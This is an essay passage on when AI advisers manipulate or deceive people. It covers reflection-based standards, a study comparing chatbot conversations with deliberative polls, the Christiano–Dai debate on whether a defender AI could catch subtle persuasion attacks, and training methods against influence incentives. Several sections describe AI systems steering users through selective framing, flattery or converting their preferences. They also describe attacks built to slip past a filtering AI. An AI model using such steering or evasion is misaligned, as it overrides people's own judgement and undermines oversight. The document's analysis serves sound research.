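Suppose a man gives a treatment a 50 percent chance of working, and would settle on 60 percent after reading everything. A message that raises his estimate to 68 percent brings him closer to 60. One that raises it to 75 percent leaves him further away, so it is deceptive even though it moved him in the right direction. One-sided selection of facts is also deceptive by this standard if it has the same effect. In the earlier example of 100 facts about a job, a listener who heard them all stayed at 50 percent, so any selection that moved her estimate would be deceptive, whatever the adviser was trying to achieve.

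For choices, Tarsney compares what the person does after the message with what she would have done if the speaker had not intervened. The patient refuses the operation if she hears nothing, which leads to some odd verdicts:

| What she hears | What she does | If she would endorse accepting | If she would endorse refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate only | Accepts | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
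| Death rate only | Refuses | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Both figures | Accepts | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

A patient might refuse an operation if she read all the information about it. Under this test, an adviser that quotes only the death rate to keep her from having the operation does not manipulate her, because she would have refused anyway. But an adviser that gives every patient both the death rate and the survival rate does manipulate her if she then agrees to the operation.

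### Leaving out intent and perfection

The even-handed adviser can fail because the definition ignores its aims. Tarsney leaves them out partly because philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and partly because a particular system's intentions would be hard to discover. Looking at the intentions of the people behind the system doesn't always help. When a language model invents a slander about a real person, nobody may have meant to deceive anyone, and a political campaign's automated messages could mislead voters without the staff knowing. A system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous, he argues, "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Klenk thinks unintended manipulation may prove a much greater threat than people who use generative AI to manipulate on purpose.

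The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because Tarsney's person has just the public record, may misread it or reason badly, and has to finish at some point. Philosophers often imagine a person who knows every relevant truth, reasons flawlessly and never runs out of time. Tarsney avoids that standard because nobody can know what a real person would conclude under perfect conditions, so whoever enforced it would have to supply the answer. Standards based on truth or rational belief carry a similar risk. They might allow a system to hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people reached the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. By contrast, researchers can put people in roughly semi-ideal conditions and see what they decide.

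### Whether one mind could hold all the information

The main objections to idealised reflection come from a debate about well-being. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such theories are unworkable. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls the example of comparing all the first kisses someone might have. The informed self would have to know what each would be like, but after several kisses nobody can experience another as a first.

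*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs the 1994 argument, presents it as a dilemma. An informed self might live through each possible life in turn and remember them all, but its memories would change how the later lives felt. If it forgot each life before starting the next, its separate verdicts might conflict, and somebody would need a way to combine them.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin's review (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor able to appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to listen to such an advisor.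 Someone without empathy may not care what a more empathetic version of herself would want, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it.

Norlin points out that these arguments count only against full-information standards, not against standards based on what a person is capable of knowing. Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being available. The patient doesn't need to live through every possible life to decide about an operation, so Tarsney's standard largely escapes this objection. But it has a smaller version of the problem, because no one could read the whole public record on a common operation. Researchers who wanted to approximate semi-ideal conditions would have to choose what she read, in what order and in what words, which would give them much the same power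 over her as the adviser has.

A more damaging worry is that information can distort judgement. Sobel's 1994 paper suggested that the informed self might find the actual self so pathetic that it would wish that self dead. *Against utilitarianism* dismisses this as attributing human weaknesses to an ideal being, but the person in semi-ideal conditions is human and can have those weaknesses. If the patient read everything about her operation, she would find many vivid accounts by people it had harmed and might become far more frightened than a 10 percent death rate warrants. If that fear led her to endorse refusing the operation, an adviser that led her to accept it by giving her accurate figures would count as manipulative.

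### Different routes of reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that people should value what their idealised selves would value, but he has set out several problems with it. If engineers gave a machine the fixed goal of maximising paperclips, extra knowledge would help it make more of them without changing that goal. People have conflicting desires, intuitions and habits rather than one fixed goal, and when they reflect they have to settle which to follow. The result may depend on what they read first or whom they happen to meet.

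Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Does reflecting well include reading it? She might regard the book as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes.

Carlsmith considers several ways of picking out the correct route and finds problems with all of them. Even with full information, people would still have to decide how to trade off the things they care about. Their current opinions about how to reflect may be confused or mistaken. Asking how they would want to reflect after reflecting well is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. It also rules out very little, since brainwashed people may approve of their brainwashing, as Beth did.

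Different ways of reflecting may still lead a person to similar conclusions. Carlsmith doubts that many of a person's possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and some vagueness about the rest may be harmless. But he concludes that no hypothetical self can settle the matter for people, who have to decide how much authority to give such a self.

Researchers could test how much the order of the material affects a given decision. They could give similar job-seekers the same complete file, with half reading about work first and the rest reading about family first. If 90 percent of both groups accepted the job, it would make sense to speak of what such people would conclude on reflection. If 70 percent of one group accepted and 40 percent of the other, many of them would have no single conclusion to reach. A superhuman adviser could lead such a person to either answer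 and truthfully say that she might have reached it by reflecting. The standard therefore gives people the least protection on questions where an adviser can steer them most easily.

Another difficulty is that the listener may be unable to understand the reasons for the conclusion she would reach. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that urges him to create a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It says that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it cannot explain why in terms he would understand. An adviser that said "you would agree if you knew what I know" would put its listener in the same position, because she could only take the prediction on trust, even if it was correct.

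### Reaching the right conclusion by any method

Tarsney judges influence by its results rather than its method. The doctor in the earlier example gets a reluctant patient to take a drug by making it clear that a refusal would upset the doctor. By Tarsney's standard, this is not manipulation if the patient would endorse taking the drug after studying the evidence. Nor is it deception, provided that the doctor's displeasure is real. But a lie about side effects could count as deceptive about the drug's risks even if it led the patient to a choice he would endorse.

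Tarsney ignores the method of influence because people may believe a very trustworthy system without deliberating, and good advice may also work through intuition or rules of thumb. Under a definition that made all such influence objectionable, a great deal of useful help would be objectionable too. El-Sayed and colleagues, in contrast, hold that deception always does a high level of process harm, whatever its outcome, because it circumvents rational decision-making.

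Both points can be right, because the two standards protect different things. Tarsney's protects people from being led to conclusions they would reject after better reflection. That is more respectful than leading them to whatever an expert thinks is true, since the listener's values and even her errors of reasoning partly determine which conclusion counts as right. In Enoch's terms, it guards against alienation but does little for sovereignty. A superhuman adviser could predict what the job-seeker would decide after a month of reflection, then get her to decide it in five minutes by praising her courage. She would reach the right answer for her but would have had almost no part in finding it.

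Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes that an informed self should not give advice that the actual person could not, even in principle, reasonably accept. The actual person doesn't have to follow the justification herself, as long as someone she has good reason to trust could follow it. Without such a justification, advice becomes an imposition. This limit would rule out the recommendation of the galaxy-sized brain, but not the doctor's show of displeasure, because another doctor could see good reasons for taking the drug. To protect the patient's say in the decision, the limit would have to cover how the adviser influences him as well as what the adviser recommends.

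### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Even as a test of outcomes, the standard is hard to apply. Evaluators would have to compare what people believe before talking to a system, after talking to it, and after long, well-informed study. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model and considers it unrealistic on a large scale.

An easier method is to use the results of reflection that people have already done. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the changes of opinion in four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and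 2023, with those that AI conversations produce.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from the polls, on subjects such as voting rules, taxes, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. Each participant rated a group of related proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models, which were not told to persuade, were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest, as a control group, talked about travel.

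The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others.

Polarisation fell in the polls but not after the AI conversations. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls. It rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing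 views are less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

The association is encouraging, but it is far from showing that the models led each person towards her own considered view. It concerns average changes across proposals, and the people who changed their views in the conversations may not be the kind who would have done so in a poll. We also can't infer much about the size of the changes from an association. If three proposals gained 1, 2 and 3 points in the polls but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points after AI conversations, the two sets of changes would be perfectly correlated. And the polls are only a stand-in for good reflection, because somebody has to choose the briefing materials.

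Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model could move opinion in the same direction as a poll by different means, and a model that gave people better information than the poll did might rightly move them the other way. Training would make the first problem worse, because a model rewarded for matching the polls would learn to flatter people if flattery were the fastest way to get the same results as deliberation.

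### Whether an equally capable defender could recognise the push

The listener might instead have an AI of her own that checks messages before she reads them. Tarsney favours such defensive systems and thinks they would have an advantage even over somewhat stronger persuaders. It is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. The conspiracy experiments lend this some support, since the instruction to be truthful weakened the case for the theories much more than the case against them. Liars also have to keep their lies consistent, but that doesn't help the defence against a persuader that tells only truths.

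Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, and the computer engineer Wei Dai debated online whether such a defence could work. Dai imagined an attacker telling an AI to talk to Christiano, perhaps for years, and convert him to some ideology without setting off his filters. He asked how the filters would distinguish this from ordinary conversation. Christiano replied that recognising a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If the attacker drafts many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead him, an equally capable defender will predict the same effect and can warn him of the error.

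He supported this with a simple case. Let X be the judgement a listener would reach after idealised deliberation, and X′ the judgement she actually reaches. Her AI sees X′ and forms a best guess, X″, about X. An attacker sends a message, M, to distort X′ and thereby mislead the AI. Let K be everything the attacker knows, and suppose that the AI knows it too. The attacker's forecast of the AI's guess is then

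E[X″ | K, M] = E[ E[X | K, M, X′] | K, M ] = E[X | K]

The message drops out at the end because the attacker chose it using only K, so it adds no information about X beyond K. The attacker therefore cannot expect any message to move the AI's guess in a particular direction. The same principle kept the judge's average belief fixed in the prosecutor's case.

For example, suppose the AI thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer, and that the listener's own judgement is right 80 percent of the time. If she says yes, the AI normally becomes 80 percent confident in yes. But suppose an attacker sends her a message that would make her say yes whatever the truth. An AI that understands the message stays at 50 percent, because her answer is no longer evidence of which answer is right.

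The AI is safe from the attacker, but the listener still believes the answer is yes. To help her, the AI has to explain the problem, block the message or disregard her opinion. The last two take a decision away from her.

Dai doubted the assumptions behind the simple case. He was concerned about an attack that resembles a normal conversation about philosophy or how to live, but that an AI has optimised to produce a particular conclusion. It might contain a mistake that neither the listener nor her AI could detect, since nobody has worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth on such questions. Dai also asked how the AI would calculate how far a message pulled someone away from idealised deliberation. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined the ideal process. He added that real people also learn from one another, and that an attacker may know things about other people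 that the defender doesn't.

Dai considered a filter that flags anything a speaker would not naturally say, but worried that it would make people who had honestly changed their minds look suspicious. Moral progress would then depend on which changes of mind the filters accepted as natural. If the filters were wrong early on, people might no longer trust one another enough to correct them. Christiano preferred to judge the likely effects of each message rather than whether its sender seemed compromised.

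He also described a subtler attack, in which the attacker thinks of several natural remarks and always sends the one that most favours its conclusion. No single remark would look unusual, but Christiano expected the defender to notice after a while that the errors all favoured the same conclusion. Whether it would notice depends on how often honest remarks would favour that conclusion. If half of them did, ten favourable remarks in a row would occur in only one in 1,024 honest conversations. If the conclusion were well supported and 90 percent of honest remarks favoured it, the same run would occur in about 35 percent of honest conversations and would be very weak evidence of an attack. To recognise the attack, the defender has to know how strongly honest discussion would favour the conclusion, and on a disputed moral question that is close to knowing the answer.

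## Informing people without aiming at a conclusion

An adviser that wasn't aiming at a conclusion would still inform people but wouldn't steer them, so they wouldn't have to detect a subtle push. It would tell the patient what she needs to know as clearly as it could, and choose its words without regard to whether she then has the operation.

### Two rules for choosing a message

Let m be a message and b a belief that the adviser might want the listener to hold. The two kinds of adviser follow different rules:

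Steering: choose the m that maximises P(b | m)

Informing: choose the m that maximises relevance(m) + accuracy(m) + clarity(m)

Only the steering rule includes a target belief, b. An informing adviser may know exactly how likely each message is to produce b, but it doesn't use that probability to choose what to say.

An adviser trying to inform the patient gives her both figures, regardless of what anyone wants her to do, because together they are more complete than either one alone and no less accurate. An adviser trying to steer her chooses whatever wording leads to the answer it wants, or says nothing if silence works better.

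A fact is relevant if it gives someone with her values a reason to choose one way or the other. The surgeon's accent might change her mind, but it isn't relevant because it gives her no such reason. Clarity, unlike relevance, depends on her reactions, since words that one patient follows easily may baffle another. The adviser could estimate clarity by predicting whether she will be able to say afterwards how many patients in a hundred survive and how many die. So an adviser that aims to inform also uses its insight into the listener, but does so to be understood.

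### Removing the reward for changing someone's mind

Writing the informing rule down is easier than building a system that follows it. Developers train many systems by rewarding results, and if changing people's minds improves the results, a system can learn to change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove that incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately controlling it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method has four steps:

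1. Draw a diagram of how the system's actions affect its reward, including the effects that run through the person's views.
2. Mark those views as delicate.
3. Choose a default action, such as saying nothing, and estimate what the person's views would have been if the system had taken it.
4. Score every possible action as if the person held those default views.

The system can still change what people think, but it earns nothing by doing so. Harms's formula, by contrast, penalises the change itself.

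The suspicious man accepts surgery only if he hears the death rate alone. Suppose his adviser earns 10 points if the man has the operation, 3 points for giving him both figures, and 1 point for giving him only one.

| What the adviser tells him | What he does | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate only | Refuses | 1 | 1 |
| Death rate only | Accepts | 11 | 1 |
| Both figures | Refuses | 3 | 3 |
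| Nothing | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours giving the death rate alone. Under the path-specific score, the adviser gets no credit for his consent, because he would have refused if the adviser had said nothing. It therefore scores best by giving both figures.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A man is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river and collects 10 points, while the path-specific robot takes the long way round for 1 point. But if the man falls in by accident, the path-specific robot takes the short path. An adviser of this kind could likewise respond to a patient who had changed her mind for her own reasons.

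The method worked less completely in a simulated recommender system, where users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if undirected influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and face influences that pull in many directions. This argument is weaker if most people consult the same adviser.

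Designers also have to estimate views that the person never held, which usually takes a simulation or strong assumptions, and decide what counts as delicate. If they count everything in the patient's mind as delicate, the adviser gets no reward for helping her understand the risk. To exclude her understanding, they need a way to separate it from her decision.

### What to aim for when preferences can change

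Training the system to give people what they want may not avoid this, because the system may change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting a person's scoring of the system's actions depend on a mental state that those actions can change.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob would at first score being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for showing him the theories three times and 0 for leaving him alone, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. They compared eight possible targets for such a system and found a fault in each.

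| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Nothing the person wanted earlier counts |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can still push people into lives they come to dislike |
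| The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One set that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives roughly in the fourth row. They illustrate the weakness of these objectives with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. A system that judges by the preferences he would have if left alone encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has become a poet and hates it. A version that reassessed Derek before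 each decision, as the robot does with the man in the river, might let him stop, but it would still have persuaded him to start.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows influence only when every version of the person considers that influence at least as good as inaction, so it could permit lessons that a student welcomes both before and after taking them. It forbids converting Bob, but it would also stop a personal trainer from nudging a tired client who doesn't want to exercise, even if the client would be glad of the nudges once he had more energy. Carroll and colleagues give a version of the trainer case with the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would judge the two cases differently, so any difference between them must come from something other than the before-and-after preferences in the model.

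The result is strong evidence against a simple fix, because Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system knew everyone's preferences and how they would change, which real systems would have to guess. It covers only eight targets, so it does not prove that no good target exists. Carroll and colleagues also point out that their model has no direct way to express how a person wants to be influenced, as opposed to which outcomes they want. The informing rule addresses how people are influenced, because it scores the message itself. It therefore gives the adviser no reason to make patients easier to please, though somebody still has to set the standards of relevance and clarity.

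Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to Carroll and colleagues by giving up on neutrality. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so they propose limits on how systems may do it. One limit caps how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline. For a tutoring system, for example, the baseline could be the effect of a human tutor rather than the effect of saying nothing. Another limit rules out systems that are expected to make people's factual beliefs less accurate. A third is that people, looking back, should not strongly prefer that things had gone differently.

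The budget addresses one weakness of Harms's shorter baseline, which is that gradual change barely counts. Kanwal and Tran add up the person's distance from the original baseline over time, so moving someone by 0.1 percentage points on each of 300 occasions uses 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 30 = 4,515 units of the budget.

These limits would not protect the patient, because an adviser could stay within all of them and still choose the wording that gets her to consent. Kanwal and Tran also leave open the baseline and the size of the budget, as choices that depend partly on values. Another follow-up, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), considers the changing preferences of a whole population instead of one user, which is a different problem from deciding what an adviser may say to one person.

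### Choosing influences in advance

People could also decide beforehand what they want to be influenced by. This idea appears in discussions of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know. One of the report's examples is an advertisement so persuasive that people who see it fill the world with paperclips and are delighted with the result. They would approve of the advertisement if asked afterwards, but would firmly refuse to see it if asked beforehand and given an honest forecast of what it would do to them.

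A commenter on Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* summarised a more elaborate version from the report's appendix. Each action the AI could take leads to a different future self of the person, and the AI takes an action only if these selves, taken together, like it. Most of them never saw the advertisement, and they are horrified when they ask the AI what happened to the one who did. If only the influenced person had a say, the AI could succeed by producing that person's approval, but here it would also have to win over selves it never influenced.

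In the commenter's main example, the AI can give someone a series of experiences that change how much they care about cats compared with dogs. The first moves them 1/2 toward cats or dogs, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. An AI that always chose the experiences favouring cats would move them by a total of 1, and one that always favoured dogs would move them by 1 the other way. If every sequence counts equally, the person's possible future selves are spread evenly between those extremes. Their average is where the person began, so the AI has little power to push in either direction.

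The result in this example depends on how much weight each self gets. Suppose one powerful experience favours cats and none favours dogs. Giving equal weight to the selves who had the experience and those who didn't would shift the person towards cats by half as much as the experience itself would. Someone might object that such a contrived experience should count for less, or that the AI could keep the person from it only by contrived means. The commenter expected the scheme to fail with extremely capable AI systems if people only ever deferred to future humans, and hoped people could hand the judgement to a trustworthy AI before then.

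A simpler version is a list of approved influences. Before her consultation, the patient could ask for all the risks in both wordings, a comparison with other treatments and no stories about other patients. This protects her better than a list of forbidden tricks, because it also rules out tricks that nobody has thought of. But she can't decide whether to hear a particular fact without hearing it, so she has to approve kinds of message, and the adviser can still choose among messages of an approved kind. Approved influences can also expose her to others she hasn't approved. For example, she would surely want to talk to her friends, who may be influenced by advisers of their own.

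### Caring whether the listener understands

Byrnes was attracted to the idea of an AI with no stake in what people end up wanting, but rejected it. He hopes that advanced AI will discover important and surprising things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. An AI that didn't care what its listeners believed afterwards would explain badly. Byrnes wants something like a "disagreeable nerd", who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. That means choosing words for their effect on people's beliefs, and beliefs are hard to separate from desires.

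The objection holds against an adviser that doesn't care at all what the listener thinks or understands. A teacher who explains negative numbers and ignores the students' puzzled faces will not teach them much. But the informing rule already rewards clarity, which depends on what the listener understands. One of Byrnes's commenters proposed a natural refinement, that the AI should try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments but not try to influence their final conclusion. If people understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not look for a way around the prejudice.

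Informing people is easy to distinguish from aiming at a conclusion when they can understand an argument and still reject it. The distinction is harder to draw when understanding the argument leads them to agree. For example, a man tests positive for a rare disease and is sure that he has it. Of every 1,000 people who take the test, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 99 also test positive. Only 9 of the 108 people with positive results have the disease, so his chance of having it is about 8 percent. Anyone who follows this reasoning will agree, and an AI adviser can predict that before explaining it.

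An adviser that wants a patient to understand may give exactly the same explanation as one that wants him to agree, and understanding reliably produces agreement about the number. But the advisers will act differently if he says halfway through, "Fine, I believe you." The one that wants agreement will stop there. The other will keep explaining, because he couldn't yet explain the figure to his wife or notice if somebody misapplied it to a different test. If he follows every step but still wants a biopsy because he can't bear an 8 percent risk, the adviser that wants him to skip the biopsy will look for another argument, while the one that wants him to understand will stop.

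The adviser needs a measure of understanding that doesn't count agreement as evidence. Otherwise, it could treat every disagreement as a misunderstanding and keep explaining until the listener gave in, as people often do in arguments about politics. It could give the man the figures for a rarer disease and ask him to work out the risk. On disputed questions, it could ask the listener to state the best case for each side. Another commenter asked how someone could tell from the inside whether they were Byrnes's nerd or a true believer in a conspiracy theory, who also sincerely wants people to understand. Asking for both sides helps somewhat, because a true believer can rarely describe the other side fairly.

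Some kinds of understanding are also hard to separate from a change in values. In the same discussion, Harms said that an AI should be free to tell him that a shop is closed, but shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Yet someone who has read only the statistics may not fully understand what a pig's life on a factory farm is like. Deciding how vivid an account must be to convey that understanding is a moral judgment, and the adviser can foresee how each choice will affect the person's views.

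Another commenter would limit the AI mainly to answering questions that people have asked. An AI helping to write the rules for its own behaviour, for example, could explain the considerations its developers wanted to know about, without weighing which rules they would then write. If it thought they were about to make a mistake, it could leave a note saying so, with reasons they could follow, but it shouldn't frame the whole discussion to get a different rule. The commenter accepted that such an AI would be less useful in some respects, but Byrnes thinks people can't do without that usefulness.

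### Foreseeing a conclusion without selecting it

An adviser that follows the informing rule perfectly and foresees every conclusion can still steer a listener if it has several equally relevant, accurate and clear messages and may choose freely among them. Suppose it has ten equally good ways of describing the job in the other city, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of being one that would lead this listener to accept. The chance that at least one of them would is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, so an adviser that wants her to accept will nearly always succeed.

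Choosing among them at random brings the figure back to 30 percent. Her answer may still depend on the wording, which is a weakness in how people decide, but no one has exploited it. She is like the patient who happened to pick up a leaflet in the waiting room. The choice must be truly random and include messages that are nearly as good as the best one. Otherwise, an adviser that scored its own messages could break ties with tiny differences in "clarity".

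Randomness doesn't correct a bias in the standards themselves. A higher salary is easier to state clearly than the slow loss of old friendships, so an adviser that chose the five clearest facts about the move might tend to favour going, for thousands of listeners, without anyone intending it. The adviser would also know this was happening. If it added facts against the move until half its listeners stayed, it would be aiming at a conclusion again. It could instead check whether listeners can describe what they would lose as well as what they would gain, and spend more words on whichever they had missed. This might change how many people accept, but the adviser would be doing it to improve their understanding.

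Training can reintroduce the same bias. If developers reward an adviser for high ratings, and people give higher ratings to explanations that leave them pleased with their decision, the adviser will gradually learn to treat whatever pleases them as relevant. Its rule for choosing messages would still not mention any conclusion, so an auditor who read only the rule would miss the bias. The auditor would also have to examine how the adviser had learned to score messages as relevant or clear.

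## Teaching as a precedent for influence across a large gap

An adviser that picks facts by learned standards of relevance and clarity is doing what schoolteachers do. A history teacher decides which wars a class will study and from whose point of view, and few of the pupils could say what was left out. Parents have even more influence, since they choose a child's language, stories and neighbourhood without asking permission and can often predict how the child will react.

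Hardly anyone thinks adults must leave children alone in order to respect them. A child who was never taught to read, argue or weigh evidence would grow up less autonomous. Education is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that a large capability gap rules out respect. Whether it is also a precedent for a superhuman adviser depends on what makes teaching acceptable, and philosophers of education disagree about that.

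### What adults owe the person a child will become

Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), an article about his essay, explains that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. A baby can't walk, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to walk later. Adults can violate other rights in the same way by closing off options before the child can choose among them. Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

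Maximising opportunities is hard because an hour spent practising the violin can't be spent swimming. The idea of a trust also doesn't fit an adult, who already holds her rights. But Feinberg's concern with whether someone can still change course carries over. The job-seeker can probably move back if the adviser leads her to accept the job, but the adviser closes off much more of her future if it leaves her unable to make decisions without it.

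Eamonn Callan's *Creating Citizens* (1997) sets a standard that goes beyond keeping a child's options open. Callan argued that parents wrong a child if they make her "ethically servile", so that even as an adult she cannot seriously question their ideals. He also thought that citizens of a free society have to understand why reasonable people disagree with them, and that children can't learn this without learning to question their own way of life. These arguments seem to support schools that promote autonomy whether or not parents want it. However, Schinkel (2010) finds Callan's position somewhat ambiguous, because some of Callan's remarks favour a less intrusive approach.

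Harry Brighouse distinguishes promoting autonomy from facilitating it. A school that promotes autonomy tries to get its pupils to live autonomously, while one that facilitates it teaches them how to assess arguments and evidence and lets them decide whether to apply those skills to their own lives. A girl from a devout family could learn to examine the case for her religion and still choose to trust her elders. *Ideas that deserve to flourish*, a review of Brighouse's work in Tes, objects that even facilitating autonomy imposes a liberal belief system on everyone. The objection has some merit, since learning to question things may change a person. But teaching pupils these skills gives them a choice about whether to use them, which they wouldn't otherwise have.

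*Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy* (Brighouse, 1998) also discusses a problem similar to that of the persuader that produces its listener's approval. A liberal state needs its citizens' free consent, but if its schools have taught them to be loyal, their consent proves little. William Galston had recommended a "nobler, moralizing history" full of heroes, because he thought few people would come to accept liberal principles by reasoning. Amy Gutmann wanted schools to teach critical thinking too, but held that children must feel repelled by bigotry before they can appreciate the reasons against it. Brighouse accepts that some values have to be taught before pupils can reflect on them, but concludes that a state may do this only if it later has pupils examine those same values critically. By that standard, an AI adviser that teaches critical thinking in general would also have to encourage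 people to examine how it chooses what to tell them.

Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, argues that parents wrong a child by enrolling her in a religion, even if they give her everything she needs to think for herself as an adult. The same applies to atheists who encourage a young child to reject religion. Clayton compares parents to the state. People do not choose the state they are born into, and it coerces them, so it should act on principles they can accept whatever their religion. Children do not choose their parents either. A small child has no considered convictions for her parents to override, but she may later reject what they did. Her parents can't know which convictions she will come to hold, and they can raise her well without any religion, so they have a strong reason not to enroll her in one. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt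 to Convince Their Children*, points out that such views depart from the common-sense view that parents may try to influence their children's values.

Clayton's argument relies on nobody knowing what the child will later believe, so a superhuman predictor poses a problem for it. A parent who did know could adjust the child's upbringing until the child was certain never to reject it. The child would have no complaint as an adult, but would have had less say in her convictions than any ordinary child. The wrong must therefore lie in one person setting another's ends, which conflicts with the ideal of independence that Clayton starts from. On this reading, his objection applies to a superhuman adviser that shapes people's religion or politics, but not to one that teaches them fractions.

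### Four tests for indoctrination

Even people who reject Clayton's view think that some teaching is indoctrination. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) divides theories of indoctrination into those about what a teacher teaches, how the teacher teaches and what results. Other philosophers look at the teacher's intention. We can compare these tests by imagining a superhuman teacher that gives lessons on nuclear power. It says only true things, explains its reasoning and answers every question, but it chooses its facts so that each pupil will end up in favour of nuclear power.

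The teacher passes a test for indoctrination based on content, because it teaches ordinary facts and never states a doctrine. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a test based on method, under which indoctrinators instil beliefs "with no regard for argument or evidence." The teacher passes this test too, because its lessons are full of argument and evidence. A stricter test could count one-sided selection of facts as a bad method, but every teacher selects facts, so an inspector would need to know why this teacher chose the ones it did.

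Ivan Snook's test concerns that motive. He says teachers indoctrinate if they intend pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. The superhuman teacher fails if it would have argued for nuclear power whatever the facts were. But an inspector may not be able to find out what a machine intends, and the test misses a teacher whose training gave it a bias nobody intended. Casement (1983) argued in *Another Look At Indoctrination* that even human teachers can indoctrinate without intending to, and that philosophers should pay more attention to the learner's experience.

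Outcome tests measure whether pupils can still think critically about the subject after the lessons. They suit AI best because researchers can apply them without knowing the teacher's intentions. Suppose researchers tell a teacher to make half of a class support nuclear power and the other half oppose it. After the lessons, 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second support it, so the measure of control, C, is 0.6. Someone else then gives all the pupils the facts that the teacher left out. If support moves to 55 and 45 percent, C falls to 0.1, and the pupils have kept their ability to reconsider. If the figures hardly change, the teacher has probably indoctrinated the pupils.

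A teacher can pass this test and still steer pupils by leaving out facts they may never come across. A teacher that could foresee which facts they would miss wouldn't need to damage their reasoning. The outcome test therefore detects a serious wrong, but it doesn't protect people from an adviser that leaves their reasoning intact and controls what information reaches them.

### Help that the teacher takes away

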